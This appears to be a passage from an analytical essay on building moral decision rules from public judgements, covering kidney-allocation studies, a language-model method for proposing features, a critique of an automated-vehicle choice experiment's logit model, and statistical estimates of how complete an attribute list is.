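Rules that ignore small differences are harder to accommodate. One participant compared years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and consider three patients: Xavier would gain 20 years and has no dependents, Yusuf would gain 16 and has one, and Zoe would gain 12 and has two. Yusuf beats Xavier because their years are close and he has more dependents. Zoe beats Yusuf for the same reason. But Xavier beats Zoe, because eight years apart is not close.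 No formula that gives each patient a single score, including the Bradley-Terry model, can reproduce this cycle.

It isn't obvious that a formula should reproduce a rule whose verdicts form a circle. Someone who saw all three verdicts together would probably want to change one. Keswani and colleagues want models to capture the rules that people apply deliberately and leave out noise, and this kind of rule seems to fall somewhere between the two.

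The finding that half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules rests on what 20 people said about very few choices. Keswani and colleagues did not test whether formulas with thresholds predict people's choices better, and they say this still needs testing.

### Correcting the answers for ignorance and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, set out a longer procedure that combines the blank page with the supplied list. (Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on both kidney studies, so the three papers are not independent of each other.) It has six main steps:

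1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should and should not influence who gets a kidney.
2. Merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, and add features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Show the edited list to new people, who can reject features or add more, and repeat this if necessary.
4. Invent pairs of patients for whom the features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
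5. Use machine learning to build a model of each person's choices from these features.
6. Adjust the models to predict what people would choose if they were informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

The third step lets people consider attributes they forgot to name, a chance Freedman and colleagues' participants never had. It sorts the attributes into those people see as relevant, those they see as irrelevant, and those they disagree about. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list, the likely success of the transplant, age, current health, life expectancy and quality of life afterwards. The vast majority rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. People disagreed about mental health, criminal record and the number of dependents. All three had been on Freedman and colleagues' list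 of eight, with more supporters than opponents (mental health was part of "attitude"). Counting only the people who think of an attribute can therefore make it look more widely accepted than it is.

Overlap between features remains a problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether age and current health are just stand-ins for life expectancy, and propose experiments that vary life expectancy independently of both. They concede that no feasible set of experiments could answer every question of this kind.

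The idea behind the last step comes partly from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To correct for ignorance, researchers would give different groups different amounts of information, measure how their choices change, and predict what the less informed would have chosen with more information. To detect confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives great weight to a feature only when there are nine, the number of features may have confused them. But people can also have a reason to change how much weight they give a feature. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants gave more weight to the waiting list in one comparison because the patients were closer on everything else. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that such reasons may be hard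 to tell apart from confusion.

To reduce bias, they would leave out features that people reject, such as race. A postcode can still reveal a patient's race, so they would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney, and correct the model if they don't. The system therefore has to keep data on race for the check, even though it isn't allowed to use that data to choose a patient.

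Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the corrections help people apply their own standards rather than imposing the researchers', because nearly everyone already regards ignorance, confusion and bias as faults in a moral judgement, at least in other people's. The principle is convincing, but someone still has to decide which information to provide. A film about a patient's week on dialysis and a table of survival rates are both informative, and they could lead people to different judgements.

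Another objection is that even a fully informed public could be wrong. The reply is that its judgement would be evidence of what is right, not proof. Some people also worry about computers deciding who lives, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that doctors would still decide. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to choose a patient. A model of the surgeon's own judgements, corrected for the usual errors, could warn him when his choice differed from the one he would normally make. Critics also fear that people who rely on such a system will lose the ability to judge for themselves and miss its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these dangers overblown and think the benefits outweigh them, but offer little argument for this.

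They concede more to the objection that moral considerations don't have fixed weights. Having five children may be a reason to give someone the kidney, but perhaps not if that person has been convicted of child abuse. They hope machine learning will capture some of these interactions. The corrections are still largely a plan, and they say they have not tested all of them.

### Letting a language model propose features

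A language model can suggest features that neither the researchers nor the participants thought of. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), software first groups scenarios by how people judged them. A language model then reads the scenarios in each group, without moral labels, and proposes short yes-or-no features that they share and the other groups lack, such as "Consent expressed by the victim". Each scenario becomes a row of yes-or-no answers, one per feature, and each feature gets a weight based on how much it helps to predict people's judgements. One benchmark used 50 scenarios about stealing, and OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted and evaluated the features.

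The comparison with human judgements matters because a language model can always produce a plausible list of features. A feature that doesn't help to predict what people think should get little weight. But prediction is a weak test of relevance, since a feature may only be correlated with the one people care about, and with only 50 scenarios some features will fit by chance. The method is also limited to scenarios that somebody has written. If none of them mentions a child, the model is unlikely to propose children as a feature. The model's suggestions would fit best into the second step of Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's procedure, because people could still reject them in the third.

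### What people do not know or will not admit

Asking people for their reasons can reveal only the ones they are aware of and willing to state. Keswani and colleagues say their analysis cannot detect considerations that participants left unspoken. A few participants gave reasons that didn't add up to a clear strategy, or seemed to change strategy from one pair to the next. The researchers suspect that unstated factors may have influenced these participants' choices.

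People may not name race as an attribute even when it influences their decisions. Hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that white patients should get priority, and most people sincerely believe that they shouldn't. Freedman notes in her thesis that many people nonetheless show an implicit racial bias in everyday decisions. An anonymous questionnaire may make people more candid, but it can't help them report an influence they haven't noticed.

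Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each one counts, which fits what Keswani and colleagues heard. They also propose comparing the features people say should matter with those that actually affect their choices. The Moral Machine allows this comparison for social status, where players' choices in the dilemmas conflicted with their slider settings. Researchers can't make the comparison for race with Freedman and colleagues' data because the profiles never mentioned it. Leaving race out keeps the algorithm from learning a racial prejudice directly, but it also prevents researchers from finding out whether participants have one.

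A hidden influence can also be a good reason that nobody put into words. Someone might keep choosing the patient with fewer other chances of a transplant without naming that as a reason. If researchers pointed out the pattern, that person might well want to add the reason to the list. To find such cases, researchers would have to use comparisons that include features nobody had named, and then show people what their choices had in common.

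## Testing a list by how well it predicts choices

Researchers who estimate weights from people's choices, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney allocation, can use the same choices to test the list of attributes. If a formula that uses only the listed attributes predicts those choices well, the list seems to contain much of what people care about, and if not, something may be missing.

Gros and colleagues ran such a test for automated vehicles and published it in December 2025. They call the result the first empirical version of an ethical framework for these vehicles.

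### A weighted sum with noise

A plain weighted sum implies that everyone always picks the option with the higher total. Real people disagree and make mistakes, so a discrete choice model adds a random term:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ = Σₖ βₖ xᵢₖ

Here Uᵢ is the utility of option i, or how attractive it is to the person choosing. The term xᵢₖ is 1 if the option has attribute level k, such as "fatality", and 0 if it doesn't, and βₖ is the weight of that level. The noise, εᵢ, stands for everything the formula leaves out, including passing moods, misread questions and any attribute missing from the list.

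The multinomial logit model is the standard version. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter from an online course, gives its three assumptions. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve. It is independent from one option to the next, and also from one choice to the next. The probability that someone chooses option i is then

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

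With two options, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between their totals. Equal totals give each option a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the option with the higher total 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* derives. The Bradley-Terry model from the kidney study is the same formula with exp(Vᵢ) as the score. Transport planners have long used the logit model to predict how people will travel, and Gros and colleagues cite *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, which Koppelman and Bhat (2006) wrote for the US Department of Transportation.

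Software finds the weights by maximum likelihood estimation. It tries different weights, calculates how probable each set makes the choices people actually made, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. For convenience, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the choices to get the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is always negative, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model fits.

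Researchers commonly report two measures of success. McFadden's rho-squared compares the model's log-likelihood (LL) with that of a simple "null" model (LL₀):

ρ² = 1 − LL / LL₀

One measure of a model's fit is 0 if the attributes add nothing and 1 if the model gave a probability of 1 to every choice people made. Accuracy is a simpler measure, the percentage of choices for which the person picked the option that the model rated more likely. To test accuracy fairly, researchers use cross-validation, in which they fit the model to part of the data and predict the rest.

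The two measures can diverge because accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the model was. The economist Bellemare published a model that predicted 63% of cases correctly but had a pseudo R-squared, which is related to the other measure, of only 0.081.

### Eighty-seven people and thirty scenarios

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a university campus and excluded two after attention checks. Of the 89, 78% were students and 80% were between 18 and 24 years old. Each participant read 24 scenarios, drawn from a set of 30. Each scenario described two possible actions by the vehicle, A and B, in terms of six attributes. Participants chose A or B, or opted out.

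Every attribute had four levels, but no scenario used all of them. Physical harm was always a severe injury or a fatality in the 12 critical scenarios, and a minor injury or no injury in the 18 non-critical ones. Pilot study participants found it incoherent for someone to die or suffer a severe injury with little psychological harm, so the critical scenarios used only the upper two levels of psychological harm. The table shows the weights for the critical scenarios. A more negative number means the level made participants less willing to choose an action.

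| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | not used | not used | Severe injury: 0.45 | Fatality: −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | not used | not used | Moderate distress: −0.99 | Severe trauma: −1.54 |
| Moral responsibility | Fully responsible: 0 | Partially: −1.40 | Not responsible: −1.89 | Pushed, or similar: −1.47 |
| Fair innings | Over 80: 0 | 50–70: −0.33 | 20–49: −1.77 | Child: −1.30 |
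| Legality | Fully legal: 0 | Minor infraction: −1.71 | Moderate: −1.24 | Severe: −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal: 0 | Low: 0.49 | Moderate: −0.41 | High: −0.60 |

Despite the paper's definition of legality, the experiment did cover lawbreaking by the vehicle. The levels of legality describe the vehicle's own behaviour, such as entering a bus lane or running a red light.

Gros and colleagues estimated one model for the critical scenarios, with a rho-squared of 0.43, and another for the non-critical ones, with 0.46. In cross-validation, the mean accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 50% for choosing between A and B at random.

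### Killing the jaywalker to spare the pedestrian

Suppose the vehicle's options are equal in legality and environmental harm. Under option A, a person over 80 who ran into the road without looking dies. Under option B, a person aged 20 to 49 who was on a crosswalk suffers a severe injury, such as a lasting disability. Both options cause severe psychological trauma. Leaving out the constants and the opt-out, the totals are

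V(A) = −0.70 − 1.54 + 0 + 0 = −2.24

V(B) = 0.45 − 1.54 − 1.89 − 1.77 = −4.75

Option A leads by 2.51 points, so the model predicts that about 92% of the time, people will let the older person die to protect the younger one from a severe injury. Death counts for 1.15 points more than severe injury, but the younger person's age and innocence together count for 3.66.

The 92% is a prediction about people's choices, whereas a vehicle with this goal function would choose A every time. The percentage also doesn't measure how justified the choice is. Some participants doubted that people should suffer worse injuries because they were more responsible for the danger.

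Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics would exclude the age weights. Without them, option B's total rises to −2.98, which is still below −2.24, so the vehicle would kill the older person anyway because of the jaywalking. (A model estimated without age would probably give the other attributes somewhat different weights.) If the function left out both age and responsibility, the vehicle would choose B.

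An explicit function has the advantage that anyone can work through such a case and object to the result. The objection might be to the public's preferences or to how the researchers estimated them, and in this study faulty estimation is a serious possibility.

### How good is 63.8%?

Rho-squared depends on the null model. SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* describes McFadden's version, in which the null model has an intercept and so can account for how often people choose each option overall. The published figures of 0.43 and 0.46 can be reproduced only with a null model that gives A, B and the opt-out a one-in-three chance each. That null model is very easy to improve on, because people opted out in just 3.4% of cases. With a null model that includes the opt-out rate but not the attributes, the critical model's rho-squared would be about 0.24, assuming that people opted out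 equally often in both kinds of scenario and otherwise split evenly between A and B. Much of the apparent fit therefore comes from predicting that people rarely opt out.

A perfect score was not possible either. According to the CBU statistics Wiki, a help site for researchers in Cambridge, this index cannot reach 1 when several people have the same values on the predictors. Here about 70 people judged each scenario, and they often disagreed. Gros and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.29 using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

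This also limits accuracy, because the model gives everyone who sees a scenario the same prediction. At best, it can predict the majority's answer every time. An alpha of 0.29 puts that limit between about 65%, if people were unanimous about some scenarios and evenly split on the others, and just under 80%, if every scenario had a similar majority. So 63.8% may be close to the best possible result or well short of it. Anyone with the published data could calculate the exact limit.

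The cross-validation was also less demanding than it sounds. Gros and colleagues divided the 2,088 choices into five parts of 417 or 418. A split by person or by scenario is unlikely to have produced such even sizes, so they must have split up individual choices. The model was therefore trained on other people's answers to the same scenarios and on other answers from the same people. A program that used no information about harm or age, and simply predicted the more popular answer in each of the 30 scenarios, would have come close to the limit.

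To test the list of attributes, the researchers would need to hold back whole scenarios from the data used to fit the model. A model with the right attributes and reliable weights could still predict what people choose in those scenarios, while the program that memorizes answers could only guess.

Gros and colleagues found that participants switched between options in 55.8% of consecutive choices, and they take this as evidence that participants were responding to the trade-offs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin each time would switch about 50% of the time. The questionnaire also repeated one scenario, which would have shown how often people contradict themselves, but the results section does not include that figure.

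### Twelve pairs and fourteen differences

Some of the weights look odd. A child's age counts less against an action than the age of a 20-to-49-year-old, although the child has more years left to live. A minor infraction counts more than a moderate one, so briefly entering a bus lane seems worse than speeding in a residential area. Someone pushed into the road gets less protection than someone on a crosswalk. Participants may have held these views, but the study's design is a simpler explanation.

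The predictions depend only on the differences between the options' totals. Adding one point to each of A, B and the opt-out doesn't change them, so the data can determine only two of the three constants. Gros and colleagues nevertheless report all three: 2.44 for A, 2.15 for B and −4.60 for opting out. These add up to −0.01, and the constants for the non-critical scenarios (1.68, 1.80 and −3.48) add up to zero. Because both sums are so close to zero, the software probably set the overall level, which the data could not determine.

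The attributes have the same problem. According to the paper, the first level of each attribute is a baseline with a weight of 0. But a fixed baseline has no margin of error, and the table lists standard errors of up to 0.53 for these zeros. In the non-critical model, the supposed baselines aren't zero. Being over 80, for example, has a weight of −0.48. The researchers seem to have estimated a weight for every level, which makes 23 parameters in the critical model, but the data can identify at most 16 quantities (14 differences between levels and two constants).

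This doesn't affect predictions of A against B, because any common shift cancels out, but it undermines the significance tests, which compare each weight with an arbitrary zero. The paper reports that moderate distress and severe trauma both had highly significant effects in critical scenarios. But every critical option involved one or the other, so only the difference between them, 0.55, could influence a choice. The paper gives a correlation of −0.95 between the two estimates, which means the difference has a standard error of about 0.37. It is therefore about 1.5 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. The difference between severe injury and death, by contrast, is about seven standard errors from zero.

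A correlation between two estimates mainly reflects how hard it is to separate them using the scenarios in the study. Gros and colleagues consider this explanation for one puzzling pair, a victim of external factors and moderate environmental damage, but it applies to all the pairs. They read the correlation of −0.95 as a sign that participants clearly distinguished the two levels, and they interpret others as moral connections in people's minds, such as one between severe trauma and the victim's responsibility.

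A more serious problem is that there were too few critical scenarios. Twelve pairs of actions yield only twelve proportions of people who preferred A to B, which cannot determine fourteen differences. The opt-outs add some information, because they show how attractive a pair was as a whole, but there were only 72 in the entire experiment, including the non-critical scenarios. Some of the weights in the table must therefore depend heavily on a few dozen answers at most. The non-critical model has 18 pairs for 16 differences, which is better but leaves little to spare.

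The standard errors are probably too small, because the model assumes that the noise in each choice is independent, but each participant made 24 choices. Someone who cares unusually strongly about age will show it repeatedly, and the model treats those choices as if they came from different people.

Gros and colleagues noticed part of the problem. Thirteen pairs of estimates in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical model had correlations above 0.8 or below -0.8. Before the cross-validation, they removed or merged weights until each model had about 14 parameters. The accuracy of 63.8% comes from these smaller models, while the published weights come from the full ones. So nobody has shown how well the published weights, including those in the worked example, predict new choices.

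### Do the weights change in an emergency?

The relevance ratings could not show whether people weigh attributes differently when lives are at stake. A choice experiment suits this question better because it estimates weights directly. Gros and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more in critical scenarios, because harming someone with no responsibility has a weight of −1.89 in those scenarios and −0.72 in non-critical ones.

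The two numbers aren't directly comparable. A logit model measures every weight relative to the noise, so if participants answer more consistently in one kind of scenario, all the weights for that kind get larger even if the participants' values are the same. Comparing ratios of weights within each model avoids this problem. In critical scenarios, the gap between a fully legal action and a severe violation was about as large as the gap between a fully responsible victim and one with no responsibility (1.87 and 1.89). In non-critical scenarios, the legality gap was about twice as large as the responsibility gap (1.01 and 0.49). This fits the earlier ratings, in which legality became more relevant when little harm was likely, but the estimates are so uncertain that the result is suggestive at best.

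### A rule that no choice could test

The full goal function has two stages. It first sorts physical harm into a low group (none or minor) and a high group (severe or fatal). If the options fall into different groups, the vehicle takes the one with less harm, whatever the other attributes are. If both fall into the same group, it compares the weighted totals.

No scenario in the experiment offered a choice between low and high harm, so the 2,088 choices contain no evidence for the rule in the first stage. Gros and colleagues left out such choices because they expected people always to avoid the more serious harm, which would have made the other attributes irrelevant. They based this expectation on a pilot study with ten participants. In the main study everyone agreed that physical harm should always be taken into account. This supports including harm in the list, but people can believe it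 without thinking that harm should always outweigh the other attributes.

The rule's verdicts also change abruptly as the harm gets worse. In the worked example, the vehicle kills the older jaywalker to save the younger person from a disability. If the younger person were only going to break a finger, the vehicle would have to let that happen rather than kill the jaywalker, even if the jaywalker had caused the danger on purpose. The second verdict is hard to dispute, but together the verdicts mean that age and responsibility can outweigh the difference between disability and death, while nothing can outweigh the difference between a minor injury and a disability. A few scenarios with mixed levels of harm would have shown whether people think this way.

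The boundary would be harder to apply in real vehicles because they have to work with probabilities. In the earlier studies, "critical" meant that harm was likely, while in this experiment it meant that the harm was severe. A small risk of death would therefore be critical only under the second definition. Gros and colleagues accept that a vehicle would need thresholds for classifying situations and could misclassify those in grey areas.

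### Why a miss need not mean a missing attribute

A complete list of attributes can still predict some choices no better than chance. Suppose half of the public always protects the younger person and the other half always protects whoever obeyed the law. The complete list is then age and legality. When a young jaywalker and a law-abiding older person are in danger, people split evenly, so a model with one set of weights for everybody predicts only half of their choices correctly.

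One remedy is to let the weights vary from person to person, as a mixed logit model does. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a choice experiment about eleven ethical attributes of AI systems, switched from a multinomial logit to a mixed logit after fitting the first model to separate subsets of the data. Gros and colleagues considered a mixed logit but decided it needed a larger sample. They also suggest looking for groups of people with similar values and giving each group its own goal function, though someone would then have to decide which group's function the vehicle uses.

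Predictions can also be wrong because people answer inconsistently. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. Most (66%) were somewhat confident in their choices, but only 8% were very confident. If people would contradict themselves in one case out of five, no list of attributes can predict their answers in those cases.

The formula may also combine the right attributes in the wrong way. Gros and colleagues gave each level of an attribute its own weight, which allows for thresholds like those in the kidney interviews. But their model still adds the weights together, so it cannot represent cases where one attribute changes how much another matters. Several participants described such a case when they said that responsibility mattered less to them if the person was a child. The researchers did not test for these interactions.

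### Why a hit need not mean the right attributes

An attribute can predict choices well just because it accompanies the one people care about. For example, the levels of the fair innings attribute in this experiment are age groups, so its weight includes every reason people have for protecting the young. Gros and colleagues had criticised the Moral Machine for leaving unclear what age stood for, but their own experiment leaves this unclear too.

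Perceived vulnerability had ranked above fair innings in Gros and colleagues' first rating study, and dropping it made this worse. If people associate vulnerability with old age or childhood, part of its influence is now counted under fair innings. If they associate it with disability, vulnerability had no influence in the experiment, because no scenario varied disability, so leaving it out could not have reduced the accuracy.

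The researchers could test vulnerability by adding it to the scenarios, for example with two people of the same age, one of whom uses a wheelchair. They would fit the model with and without the new attribute and compare how well each version predicts choices in scenarios held back from the fitting. Better predictions with vulnerability included would be good evidence that it, or something closely tied to it, belongs on the list.

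An attribute can improve predictions even if people would rather not use it. Only 10% of participants said that a vehicle should always consider fair innings, and 12% said that it never should, yet fair innings had some of the largest weights in the critical model of participants' choices.

### What participants said was missing

After participants made their choices, Gros and colleagues asked them whether the six attributes completely define a vehicle's decisions. 19% said yes, 48% said maybe and 33% said no. In the earlier studies, which used ten attributes, about half or more had said yes. The answer options may have differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a shorter list would naturally seem less complete.

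Most of the suggestions were either attributes the researchers had removed to keep the experiment simple, such as social status and damage to the vehicle, or extensions of existing attributes, such as harm to the vehicle's occupants. Gros and colleagues regard the extensions as already covered. This is true only if people weigh an injury to a passenger the same as one to a pedestrian; otherwise, the list needs another attribute to record who is inside the car.

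Many participants also wanted to know about the weather or how certain the outcomes were. The researchers reply that a vehicle would take these into account when it estimates the attributes. That works for rain, which matters because it makes a crash more likely, but it works less well for uncertainty. Some people may prefer a minor injury that is sure to happen to a small chance of a death, even if the two are equally bad on average. The scenarios presented every outcome as certain, so people's choices in them don't show how they feel about risk.

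### From the questionnaire to the road

Gros and colleagues describe their model as a first step, not "a complete ethical engine". They next want to show people simulated decisions by a vehicle that uses the function, and the reasons for each decision. If people kept rejecting decisions about responsibility, for example, the function might need an interaction or a new attribute. This test could reveal more than another round of choices, because people can object to the reason as well as the result.

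Gros writes in a January 2026 doctoral thesis that the work shows the function can feasibly be built into vehicles that operate in real time. The experiment shows only that researchers can obtain a set of weights from a questionnaire. A car could certainly calculate the weighted sum fast enough, but supplying the inputs would be difficult. The vehicle would have to predict severe trauma, estimate a stranger's age and judge who was responsible within a fraction of a second, and no one in the study tried this.

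Neither the December paper nor the thesis abstract mentions a developer or regulator adopting the function. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* that current planning systems typically rely on rigid rules, which have trouble balancing considerations such as legality, efficiency and comfort. This suggests that weighting moral attributes is not standard practice, though a company could be doing something similar without publishing it.

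## Whether a list can be shown to be complete and stable

Gros and her co-authors (2024) claim that a sufficiently large and representative sample of people can produce an exhaustive list of attributes that fully defines how automated vehicles make decisions. When they asked 100 students whether their own list was complete, the students split 51 to 49. This doesn't refute the claim, because 100 students may have been too few or too similar. Participants' opinions are also weak evidence either way, since people can't easily notice what they have forgotten.

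### How easily a hundred people miss something

Suppose a share p of the population would write down a certain attribute if asked. If n people answer independently, the probability that all of them leave it out is

P(all miss it) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Usually, far fewer people would write an attribute down than care about it. Perhaps 20% of people think it matters whether a vehicle's owner skipped maintenance, but only one in ten of those people thinks of it during a survey. Then p, the share who would write it down, is 2%, and a survey of 100 people has about a 13% chance of missing the attribute (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The survey needs 149 people to bring that chance below 5%.

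A complete list has to include every attribute that matters. If there are ten, and each person has a 2% chance of mentioning each one independently of the others, 100 people have only about a 24% chance of mentioning all ten between them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 260 people. If only 1% of people care about an attribute and one in ten of them writes it down, researchers need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of finding that attribute alone.

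Better questions can help more than larger samples. If half of the people who care about maintenance mentioned it, p would be 10%, and the chance that 100 people all miss it would fall from 13% to about 0.003%. With the old question, researchers would need more than 500 people to get the chance that low. Researchers might get more answers by asking people to imagine several different trips, or to say what would make them angry after a crash.

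The formula also assumes a random sample. Suppose only people over 65 would mention how frightening a close pass can be. They make up a fifth of the population, and one in ten of them would mention it, so p is again 2%. A random sample of 100 people would miss this attribute 13% of the time, but a sample of students of any size would always miss it. Gros and colleagues' participants were all between 18 and 34.

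In principle, the chance of missing any attribute that people would mention approaches zero as a sample grows. But a very large sample will also produce irrelevant proposals, such as the colour of the car, and a list that keeps everything fails Keeney and Raiffa's requirement that it be small. Researchers therefore need a rule for discarding proposals. If they keep only attributes that at least 5% of other participants endorse, they may discard one that matters greatly to blind pedestrians but has never occurred to anyone else.

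### Stopping when nobody says anything new

Interviewers have a similar problem, because they need to know when to stop. They usually look for saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, the sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from interviews, and researchers now use it more loosely.

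*Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data* defines saturation more strictly, as the point when interviewers have heard every relevant theme they are looking for. A complete list of attributes would meet this definition, but nobody can directly check whether a list is complete without already knowing what, if anything, is missing.

In practice, researchers use stopping rules. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one by Francis and colleagues, who suggest analysing an initial set of, say, ten interviews and stopping once three more produce nothing new. Another common rule is to stop when the latest few interviews produce at most 5% as many new themes as the first batch. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of aged care homes, used this rule. The number of new themes from family carers fell from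 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth.

Such rules work well for common themes. If one person in five would mention a theme, it will come up in at least one of twelve interviews 93% of the time. This fits the result of Guest, Bunce and Johnson, whose analysis of 60 interviews with fairly similar people reached saturation by the twelfth. Research across several cultures has needed 20 to 40 interviews.

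The rules are much less reliable for rare attributes. Suppose that after ten interviews a list still lacks ten attributes, each with a 2% chance of being mentioned by any one person. There is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that the next three people will mention none of them, in which case researchers who follow the three-interview rule will stop with all ten still missing.

*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* says that researchers often want the most important ideas rather than all of them, and suggests judging importance by how often or how early people mention an idea. Judging moral attributes this way is risky. In the kidney interviews, most of the people who considered lifestyle relevant said so only when asked.

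### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem as wartime codebreakers, and Good published the method in 1953. The idea is that if many items have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(the next mention is new) ≈ f₁ / N

The share of further mentions that would name an attribute not yet on the list can be estimated as f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of attributes mentioned exactly once and N is the total number of mentions. If a survey collects 300 mentions and twelve attributes come up once each, the estimate is 12/300, or 4%, so about one further mention in 25 would name a new attribute.

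A list that covers about 96% of what people mention may still lack many attributes, because the other 4% may be spread over many of them. Anne Chao's estimator, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, gives f₁²/(2f₂) as a rough lower limit on the number missing, where f₁ is the number of attributes that have come up exactly once and f₂ is the number that have come up exactly twice. If 12 attributes had come up once and six had come up twice, the limit would be 144/12 = 12 missing attributes.

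Published studies of moral attributes rarely report the counts needed to estimate how much a list is missing. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, eight categories account for 225 of up to 400 answers about what ought to count, and even the rarest came up six times. The researchers had already set aside the other answers, so an estimate from their table would be zero, wrongly implying that nothing was missing.

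In Gros and colleagues' drawings group, eight people proposed relevant new attributes. If each proposed a different one, then f₁ and N are both 8, and nearly every further proposal would probably also be new. If all eight proposed either environmental harm or energy efficiency, and several people named each, then f₁ is zero and the list may be missing little. Without a count for each proposal, readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

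To let others estimate how complete its list is, a study must publish every answer, including discarded ones, with an anonymous number for each participant, the category assigned to each answer, and the rules for merging categories. If one person mentions "diet", another mentions "exercise", and coders merge the two, then two attributes mentioned once become one attribute mentioned twice, and the list looks more complete. Other researchers would also need to know the exact question and whether participants had seen a list before answering.

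Even with perfect data, the estimate only applies to similar people answering the same question. It doesn't cover influences that people don't notice or won't admit to.

### Features that change sides

A designer could list every attribute people would ever mention and still not know how each one counts. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of moral particularism, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and irrelevant in a third. For example, someone who borrows a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender, but may have none after learning that the lender stole it from a library. Someone's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse.

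Dancy also distinguishes reasons from the conditions that allow them to count. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, but only if nobody forced the promise. The absence of force is a condition that allows the promise to count, not a further reason. A list could therefore include every reason and still omit the conditions under which they count.

In traffic, a pedestrian who steps out against a red light is partly responsible for the danger, which many people would count against him. If he stepped out to pull a toddler off the road, the same action may count in his favour. A simple weighted sum can't express this unless a designer adds an interaction:

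V = −2R + 3RT

R is 1 if the pedestrian stepped out on red, and T is 1 if he did so to rescue someone. The invented weights give −2 for an ordinary jaywalker and +1 for a rescuer. This works only because someone thought of rescues. Ten attributes with two levels each allow 1,013 combinations of two or more attributes, and the relevant exception may depend on an eleventh attribute.

Generalists, who think that morality follows principles, can reply that the attribute was badly described. The attribute that counts against a pedestrian is culpably causing danger, and the rescuer isn't culpable. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include its own exceptions, for example "pleasure is a reason for an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering", so principles can allow for a feature that counts for an act in one case and against it in another.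 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be some pattern in what is right, because people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases.

The generalists have a good case that there is a pattern, but people may be able to follow it without being able to write it down, just as most speakers can't state the grammar of their own language. Better descriptions are also harder to program. A camera can detect that someone crossed on red, but deciding whether they did so culpably requires a moral judgement that the list was supposed to help make. Particularism is a stronger objection to fixed weights than to lists of candidates, since a feature that counts for some acts and against others still belongs on the list.

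### Complete because it is vague

A designer can always make a list complete by including a broad enough attribute. In the 2024 paper, Gros and her co-authors say a model of harm must include "moral harm" as well as physical harm. They describe moral harm as the ethical implications of a decision, especially where welfare, rights or societal values are at stake, including effects on individuals, communities and society. It is hard to think of a moral consideration that this leaves out. A list with just physical harm and moral harm would be exhaustive but too broad for any engineer to use.

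One vague attribute, such as "moral harm", can reproduce any consistent ranking of outcomes. If the public ranks five outcomes from best to worst, a designer can assign them harm levels from 1 to 5 in the same order, and a formula that minimises harm will match the public's ranking. But because the designer needed the ranking to set the harm levels, the formula doesn't explain the ranking and can't predict where the public would place a sixth outcome. Two people who disagree about sparing a child over an adult could both say they were minimising moral harm.

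An attribute is informative only if people can work out its level before they know which option is right. "Severe injury" meets this standard much better than "moral harm". The co-authors acknowledge that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists may disagree about what moral harm is.

The breadth of the categories also affects tests of completeness. With narrower categories, some of the suggestions that Gros and colleagues counted as variations of existing attributes would have counted as new attributes. Researchers should therefore define each attribute before they ask what is missing, so that they can't widen the definitions afterwards to fit the answers.

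### A shuttle route and the open road

Whether a list is complete depends on what it is meant to cover. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, contrast a chess program, which can only make moves on a board, with systems that act in the world and can affect people. They argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical, partly because ethical tasks are rarely, if ever, well defined and the number of ways to fail grows rapidly with the number of possible actions. They recommend asking which values a system has and whose they are.

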